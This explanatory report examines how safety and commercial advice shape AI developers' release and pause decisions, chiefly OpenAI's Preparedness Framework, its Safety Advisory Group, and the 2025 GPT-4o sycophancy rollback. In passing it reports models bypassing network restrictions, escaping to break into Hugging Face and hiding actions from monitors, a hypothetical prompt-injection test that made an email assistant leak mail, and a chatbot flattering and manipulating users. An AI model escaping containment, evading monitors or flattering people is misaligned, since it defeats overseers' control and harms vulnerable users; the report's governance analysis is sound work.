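# How internal safety and commercial advice shapes AI developers' decisions to release a system or to step in

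## Which decisions are at stake, and who advises on them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, often decides whether to release a new model. This person has little time to test the model or watch people use it, and so relies on colleagues who do. Some of these colleagues look for ways the model could cause harm, while others are responsible for products, users and revenue. The two groups probably agree on many launches. When they give opposite advice, the outcome depends partly on the evidence and partly on who has the authority to stop whom.

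### The decisions, in the order a model meets them

Release draws most of the public attention, yet two decisions come before it and several follow.

The earliest decision is whether to keep training. A model gains abilities during training, and some may be dangerous before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the upper threshold, Critical, must have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and OpenAI's rule is to halt development until it has specified the safeguards. The framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands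 of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A developer can also delay training without any threshold. Anthropic postponed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks (pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text). It said the decision was independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

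The next decision is whether to deploy the system internally, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making it available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The commercial motive is speed more than sales, since a model that can do the work of AI researchers helps the leading developer extend its lead. Internal deployment also carries risk. At OpenAI, staff can give an internally deployed model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

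Outsiders see little of this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties mostly begin at external release. Public complaints, which often push a company to fix a product, cannot start before then either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment) and a safety review that a model must pass to move from one to the next. Stix and her co-authors' April 2025 statement that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent therefore now looks too strong, at least for OpenAI. It is much harder to tell from outside how strictly the company applies those reviews.

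Release means making a system available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. It can be partial. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's machines and users reach it over the internet. Developers can restrict access at launch or long afterwards. OpenAI's examples of restrictions include identity checks, limits on the number of requests, bans on users who break the rules, and reserving the strongest capabilities for customers it trusts. OpenAI can also withhold a finished model entirely, as it did in 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra.

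Once a system is running, the company has to decide whether to intervene. A rollback restores the previous version. A pause stops training, testing or use while staff find out what went wrong or strengthen the safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The following month OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training bypassed network restrictions.

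The remaining decision is whether to tell outsiders about a danger. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff first judge how severe an incident is and investigate it. They then work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities, or whether other outreach would be wise. Unlike a pause in training, a report cannot be reversed.

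### What reaches the decision-maker

The safety channel consists of the people, reports and meetings through which evidence of danger reaches whoever decides. Much of what it produces is standardized paperwork. At OpenAI, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The biology tests, for example, check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order slower work such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which it pays people to try to make the system misbehave.

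A Safeguards Report then sets out how severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each route to harm, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Since 2026 OpenAI has also used safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After launch, the channel carries incident reports. OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that watch how people use its models, act against abuse, and pass what they learn to the teams that assess the next model.

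None of this measures danger directly, so someone has to judge how much risk remains, and it matters who does. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold only because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

Who advises on catastrophic risks at OpenAI has been disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 the company had disbanded the team that assessed these risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers. Constantin worried that no single team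 now considers all the risks together. A shared superior could still do so, though this depends on how much time and detail that person gets.

The commercial channel consists of the people, metrics and meetings through which evidence about users, revenue, deadlines and competitors reaches the same decision-maker. It produces user tests, mainly A/B tests, which compare how users behave with the new version and the old one. It also produces revenue forecasts, launch dates and news of rivals' plans. OpenAI's two frameworks list what the safety reports contain but have no similar list for commercial material, so outsiders know it mostly from its apparent effects. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Pressure to meet launch dates would explain that, but so would better automation.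 OpenAI wrote in the revised framework that more frequent deployments called for tests that scale. Unless outsiders know what the company left out, the shorter reviews are only weak evidence that the reviews got worse.

There is an information asymmetry between the channels, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant things that another does not. A red-teamer knows how much effort it took to get past the model's safeguards, and whether an ordinary user might do the same by accident. A product manager knows which customers are waiting and what they will do if the launch is delayed. The chief executive knows these things only as far as somebody reports them.

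The channels are divided by role, but people cross between them. Any OpenAI employee may raise concerns about breaches of the framework, and a support ticket sent to product staff may be the first sign of an incident. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from the job listing that the company's head of preparedness works across research, policy and product teams. Safety staff also recommend release, and OpenAI expects its safety reviewers to keep their demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Safety staff have their own reasons to dislike delay. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, and when it locked down its research systems in August 2026, safety and alignment work also had to move to the new environments, though it was given priority.

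### The case for going ahead and the case for waiting

The case for releasing a model starts with the people who would benefit from using it. The abilities that worry OpenAI are also useful. Its framework lists discoveries and cures alongside the danger of biological weapons, and the protection of vulnerable systems alongside the danger of cyberattacks. A model that finds security holes can help a hospital close them. Each month of delay leaves some of those holes open, and nobody reports that harm as an incident.

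How much users lose from a delay depends on what else they can use. If a rival already sells something similar, they lose little by waiting. The rival also weakens the case against release, since a criminal whom one company turns away can go to the other. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. When a close substitute exists, both the harm to users from delay and the added danger from release are smaller, so much of the remaining argument is about the company's own place in the market.

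Some people think it matters to everyone else that a cautious developer stays competitive, because a company that falls behind loses customers, researchers and its influence over what counts as normal practice, leaving less careful companies to set the pace. OpenAI has argued something close to this. InfoCom reports that the company said its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed shared standards so that companies taking more precautions would not suffer for it.

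The argument has force, but any company can make it for any launch, and if they all act on it, they all speed up. It is most credible from a company that sometimes gives up some of its competitive position to be cautious. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's tighter security did bring significant expense and delay to research, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers.

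One argument for waiting is that some harms cannot be undone. A company can still launch a model after a month's delay, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them. One of OpenAI's criteria for deciding whether to track a danger is that the harm would be immediate or irremediable. Another argument for waiting is that the developer receives the revenue, while the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall largely on people who never bought the product and whose losses are not included in sales forecasts.

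Delay is useful, however, only if the developer uses the time to run another test, improve a safeguard or prepare a smaller first release. A three-week delay without any of these just postpones the same launch. How likely the harm must be to justify waiting depends on how large it would be compared with the loss from delay, and neither the safety channel nor the commercial channel can make that comparison alone.

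### One disagreement, four endings

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant that reads and sends its users' email. The head of safety wants to delay Tuesday's launch by three weeks. She reports that testers hid instructions in incoming messages, and that in 6 of 300 attempts the assistant forwarded private mail to a stranger. The head of product wants to keep the date. He reports that trial users love the tool, that a large customer will sign only if the launch isn't delayed, and that a competitor plans to show something similar on Thursday. Both reports are accurate, and the chief executive leans towards launching.

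If the head of safety has advisory power, she can make recommendations but cannot block the release. The chief executive may take all, some or none of her advice. In this example, he takes some of it, and on Tuesday the assistant goes to two thousand volunteers instead of everyone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the reports described above, has advisory power.

If she has a veto, she can block an action that others want, such as Tuesday's launch. The chief executive can argue with her or assign more engineers to the fault, but he cannot launch until she agrees.

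An override is a decision that sets aside an adviser's recommendation or reverses a lower body's decision. Suppose a company's rules let the head of safety stop a launch and let the chief executive reverse her decision. If she stops the launch of an assistant and he releases it to every user anyway, he has overridden her. If she could only advise, a full launch against her recommendation would also be an override, but a less visible one, because he would have no formal decision to reverse.

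Escalation means taking a question to somebody with more authority. Here the head of safety, having lost the argument, goes to a committee of the board, which lets the launch proceed on Tuesday with the email function switched off until the testers have repeated their attacks. That result depends on the committee hearing about the 6 failures in 300 from somebody who thinks they matter. OpenAI says its leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee learns about a disputed launch at least partly from the people whose decision it may have to reverse.

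## Who has the last word under the companies' own rules?

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on a release, though the board can reverse that decision. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal body that reviews the evidence of danger, can only make recommendations. OpenAI set these rules in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, with most of the detail in the one-page Appendix B. Under the main text, all of the SAG's recommendations go to leadership for a final decision, and the appendix also allows leadership to decide without the SAG.

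Other developers have their own frameworks, and the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI notes that its two main reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But similar reports and criteria don't imply a similar rule about who decides, so OpenAI's arrangement may not be typical of the industry.

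### How a launch reaches the reviewers

OpenAI applies the framework to a launch only if the system could plausibly cross a capability threshold for which the company hasn't already documented adequate safeguards. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. Some changes to an existing model also count, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). In unclear cases, the SAG decides whether the framework applies, one of the few questions on which OpenAI gives it the final say.

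Many launches that worry safety staff never reach the SAG. The assistant in the earlier example leaked private mail, which is a serious product fault but far less severe than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The SAG would have no reason to review that launch unless it also included a more capable model. OpenAI writes that other parts of its safety work deal with harms below this level, but Appendix B doesn't cover who decides when advisers disagree about them.

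In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, which took it off the SAG's list. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political use, and monitoring after release. A safety researcher who thinks a new chatbot is too persuasive would therefore have to reach the chief executive by some route other than the SAG.

For a model that the framework covers, the SAG starts with the Capabilities Report. Each automated test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the reviewers also consider how good the tests were.

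If the model has reached the High threshold, the SAG uses the Safeguards Report to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers what the model can do, how somebody could use it to cause harm, and how well the safeguards work. It also considers the risk that already exists because other developers have released comparable models. News about competitors therefore enters the decision through safety advice as well as commercial advice. A rival's poorly guarded model can make OpenAI's release look less dangerous by comparison, even if nobody uses the separate clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements.

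The SAG then has three possible findings. Suppose a model can find and exploit security holes, and testers needed one afternoon to get around its refusals:

- The SAG could be confident that the safeguards are enough anyway, perhaps because a monitor caught every attempt, and recommend deployment.
- It could ask for more evidence, such as a second round of attacks on the monitor.
- It could find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones, or different conditions of release, such as access only for security firms that OpenAI has checked.

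When the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, it is supposed to propose adequate ones. Simply recommending against release isn't on its list of options. Proposing safeguards that take six months to build could have the same effect, but the advisers still have to look for a way to launch. That seems reasonable for most models, but it works less well when nobody yet knows what an adequate safeguard would look like. At the Critical threshold, the rule to halt development covers that case.

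### What leadership can do with the advice

Under Appendix B, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Leadership can approve or reject the SAG's recommendations.

OpenAI's framework requires a model with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether they are sufficient, but leadership can reject its recommendation, which is in slight tension with the requirement. A chief executive who rejected it could say that he had weighed the same evidence and found the safeguards sufficient. He would then have overridden his advisers without, by his own account, breaking the rule. A numerical standard would make it easier to tell an override from an honest difference of judgement, but OpenAI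 doesn't define "sufficiently" in numbers, and it is hard to see how it could do so well for events that have never happened.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it can't block a decision by delaying. The clause sensibly prevents a divided committee, or a chair who delays a report, from settling a question by doing nothing, and it lets the chief executive shut down a model in an emergency without calling a meeting. But OpenAI didn't limit the clause to emergencies, for which Appendix B has a separate fast track. As written, it also allows leadership to release a model while the SAG is still waiting for test results, and it doesn't require leadership to give a reason.

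OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can settle what the SAG recommends. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to combine fresh perspectives with continuity. Short terms could also make members cautious about raising objections, because leadership can decline to reappoint a troublesome adviser without having to explain a dismissal. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since members who expect to leave after a year anyway may feel freer to speak.

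OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders, without saying which functions. That description doesn't exclude people responsible for products. If they are members, the group settles some of the trade-offs between safety and commercial interests before it makes its recommendation, and the chief executive sees only the compromise. The procedure has no separate stage for commercial advice, such as a report from product staff on users or revenue. Product staff probably don't need one, because they can talk to the chief executive directly.

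The SAG still has some power. It approves the threat models, the descriptions of how severe harm could come about, which determine what the tests look for. It can also ask for deeper studies, which take time. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive, so colleagues are likely to find out if the chief executive goes against the SAG.

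For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its findings on capabilities and its reasons for deploying. It makes no similar promise about the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, so the public might not be able to tell a release against the group's advice from one that every adviser supported.

### The board's powers in 2023 and in 2025

Under this procedure, only the board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require leadership to hand over reports and other information.

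The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) already gave the full board these powers in almost the same words, and it also contained the clause about filibusters. The more important difference between the versions is in what the board received without asking. Under the 2023 rules, the chair of the SAG forwarded each case to leadership and shared it with the board. The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, also sent a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board. Version 2 does not include the 2023 promise that the board would get the documents it needed "without needing to proactively ask".

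Suppose the SAG asks for another month of testing and the chief executive decides to launch anyway. Under the 2023 procedure, the directors would have had the SAG's case and could have contacted him before the launch. Under version 2, they have the right to demand the same document, but they would first have to suspect that it exists. OpenAI's practice may be better than this, since its leadership does brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. Even so, in a briefing the SSC hears from the people who made the decision rather than receiving a copy of the advice they rejected. The text of the framework also can't show how independent the SSC is in practice.

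OpenAI made several smaller changes in the same direction. Under the 2023 version, leadership was to consult the board when appointing the SAG, but version 2 doesn't mention consultation. Reports and decisions were to be visible inside the company, with redactions, whereas employees must now request a summary. The SAG was also to call for a safety drill at least once a year, partly to rehearse how the company would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". Version 2 no longer prioritises these drills, favouring continuous red-teaming instead. Red-teaming can find weaknesses in models and safeguards, but it doesn't show how managers respond to a serious warning shortly before a launch.

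The rule for release also changed, though perhaps by less than it seemed at the time. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking appropriate steps. But the 2023 limit applied to the score after mitigations, so OpenAI could already release a model that scored high without safeguards if its safeguards brought the score down to medium.

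The method of proof changed more. In 2023 staff were to run the same tests twice, with and without the safeguards. In version 2 OpenAI calls this approach flawed and has staff assess each safeguard separately. The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses every test question will get a reassuring score even if a patient attacker could get past the refusals in a day. But a director with no technical training can check whether a score is "medium" much more easily than whether a set of safeguards is sufficient. The new method probably measures danger better, and it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides.

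The table sets the two versions beside OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Preparedness team | No team named | No team named |
| Who recommends | SAG | SAG | SAG, with outside experts where available and appropriate |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership | Not stated |
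| Who decides on release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | Not stated; refers to Appendix B |
| Who can reverse the decision | Board | Board | Not stated; refers to Appendix B |
| What the board receives unasked | Monthly reports and the cases the SAG forwards | "Visibility into processes" (given to the SSC) | Material changes to the framework |
| Must leadership explain why it rejected the SAG's advice? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risks |

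### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has said that these rules are out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems under development. Two events had prompted the rewrite: an unreleased model being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) also described a new version in preparation.

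No finished replacement for OpenAI's framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. So it isn't yet clear whether the new framework will change who decides.

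In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The statement was not a promise, and OpenAI did describe the safeguards it required for Astra when it announced the classification. But the detailed examples of safeguards in version 2 are for the High level, so the company had to work out which safeguards to require at the Critical level when it already had a model there.

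Under version 2, OpenAI's duty to have sufficient safeguards during development begins only at the Critical level. Some requirements already go further than the written rules. According to Constantin, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring checks every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI has also argued that staff should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

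If OpenAI adopts the proposal, people who want to continue training will have to justify doing so, whereas safety staff now often have to justify stopping. The effect will depend on who accepts or rejects the documentation. If that person is also responsible for the training schedule, the requirement could become a formality. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now, given how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

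OpenAI's latest description of the review is looser than Appendix B. On 18 November the company wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas version 2 has the SAG review every covered deployment. This could mean that review has become optional, but the blog post also covers early research and internal use, where version 2 didn't always call for a review, and one verb is weak evidence either way.

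### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which would have happened a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

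OpenAI issued a denial the next day in a statement to The Next Web, Constantin's outlet. In the statement, the company named its head of safety, Saachi Jain, whom it had not previously identified as the executive in charge of this work. The Next Web printed the denial and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The remaining dispute is whether these people still form a team, and it may partly be about what "team" means. It would help to know whether anyone below the head of safety still has the job of writing about all the dangers together.

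OpenAI would not have broken its own rules by disbanding the Preparedness team. The 2023 version gave the team specific duties, including the monthly report, and the right to request an urgent review. Version 2 doesn't assign the team any duties by name, so OpenAI could dissolve it without changing Appendix B.

Under the written rules, the evidence about different dangers now comes together in the SAG, which reviews the reports for every covered deployment. But the SAG depends on what others put in those reports. A model might be fairly good at both hacking and hiding its actions from a monitor, and the combination could be much worse than either ability alone. If one group reports on the hacking and another on the hiding, the reviewers have to notice the connection themselves, possibly in the week before a launch. In 2023, a team was supposed to bring such findings together in a monthly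 report.

### What OpenAI does to satisfy the law

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For California, the document is the company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risk, including its organisational arrangements. For the EU, it is a public summary of a longer safety and security framework, so some of the detail about internal responsibility may be in a text the public doesn't see.

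Under the new framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees severe risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI doesn't state whether the board could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved. For more on who governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B. OpenAI (2026) likewise described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it announced the new document. On OpenAI's reading, then, the law requires it to name responsible entities and describe its procedures, but doesn't change who decides whether to release a system.

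Even so, the legal framework is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold. It includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The company also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, so that if something later goes wrong, investigators would at least be able to see what it believed when it went ahead.

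The Frontier Governance Framework also makes rule changes more public than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does. Under version 2, the SAG recommends amendments and leadership decides on them, so leadership can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it, though the board can reverse its decisions. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department runs the process and presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board, and the company publishes them with reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could still loosen a rule shortly before a launch, and the public might learn of it only afterwards, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

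Plaintiffs can also use a company's statements about its procedures against it in court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If a court accepts the state's argument about those assurances, a developer could be liable when its conduct departs from its published procedures, no matter who inside the company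 made the decision.

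## Why can the case for release look stronger than the case for waiting?

Whoever makes the final decision on a release depends on the evidence that reaches them, and OpenAI has described one decision in which that evidence was badly one-sided. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its testers were uneasy about the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot was flattering people. Because the update mainly changed ChatGPT's personality, staff reviewed it through the ordinary process for product updates, and it probably never reached the Safety Advisory Group.

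### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user. Besides flattery, it included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

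The company's review had several stages, and it described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch.

| Stage | What staff look at | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed test questions, no real users) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Not formally | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced model designers | Not formally | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
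| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes | Good enough to proceed |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Rarely; staff used them more to track progress | Not stated |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Not formally | Trial users liked the update |

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy at any stage. The update scored well, but experienced people disliked how it felt, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back for that reason. It launched the update, citing the positive response from trial users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

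*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported the test results that had supported the update. Engineers had built many candidate versions, picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

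The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers were blunter on Slack than in their formal feedback, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk for a while. Still, the difference matters because a company is easier to excuse for missing a vague hint than for releasing a system after its specialists had named the problem.

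The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had the older version by late Tuesday, 29 April.

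GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding, so it accepted some sycophancy to keep a more capable product.

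In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Three days later it promised changes to the review itself:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- Staff would add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process and give expert testing more weight in the final decision.
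- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and the company would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

It is hard to know how far OpenAI has kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) observed at the end of July that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The brief also asked who authorised the April update and what scores it had to reach.

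### What the numbers could not show

The people who favoured HH could cite percentages, while those who doubted it had only an impression that the model felt slightly off. A manager can compare two percentages in a minute and defend the choice afterwards, but to use an impression, the manager has to know whose it is and how often that person is right. In a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers.

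But safety evidence can be measured too. OpenAI's blocking evaluations produce scores, and the company had already decided that a poor score could stop a launch. In April it had no score for sycophancy. It could have had one, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was working on such a test but hadn't made it part of the launch process.

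Without that test, the good offline results were almost no evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The A/B test may even have been misleading, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had used thumbs-up data as part of both training and evaluation, so training would have reinforced any flaw that users reward, and the evaluation would then have scored the model higher for it. Choosing among several candidates made a sycophantic model more likely, because a company that tries several versions on users and keeps the one they like most may well end up with the most flattering one, even if no engineer intended that.

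*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, imagines a company that constantly tests small changes to its models on some users and keeps only the changes that stop people leaving. The essay is speculative, and its main evidence about OpenAI is the purchase of Statsig, a firm whose founders believed in rapid experimentation. The choice of HH is a small, real example of such selection.

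A/B tests also measure averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated, from a sample of conversations after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people across ChatGPT, but only about seven in a trial of 10,000. If all seven stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who returned would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and if they became absorbed in it and came back every day, the share would rise. Someone would have had to look at the conversations to find them, but OpenAI's investigators were at the time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation rather than psychological distress.

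### Benefits arrive before harms

Developers can see a change in how often people return soon after launch, but a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged may take weeks or months to become serious, and longer to reach a newspaper or a court. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits* reported in February 2026 that GPT-4o had received credit for large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. By the time OpenAI retired the model that month, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and a killing. A support group had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

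These cases involve a model that people used for almost two years, so we can infer little from them about the few days when HH was live. They also don't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since some of these people might have become ill anyway. Even so, nobody could have given the decision-maker figures like these in April 2025, when the A/B results were ready.

In March, a month before the update, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a study that followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. But it does make heavy use an ambiguous sign, and the product team was counting frequent return visits as a success.

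### Who has to prove the point

The same researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

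The criticism of the study may have been fair, but a reminder to take a break takes little effort to add and is easy to remove if it turns out to be useless, so it doesn't need as much proof as withdrawing a product would. OpenAI had released HH itself to hundreds of millions of people after a trial with what it called a small number of users.

OpenAI's description of its April decision has a similar imbalance. The company asked whether the testers' subjective doubts were enough to justify withholding the update, when it could have asked whether a good A/B test was enough to justify launching despite those doubts. The lack of a sycophancy test therefore weakened the case for delay, because the doubters had no test results to support them, whereas it would have weakened the case for release if the company had asked the other question.

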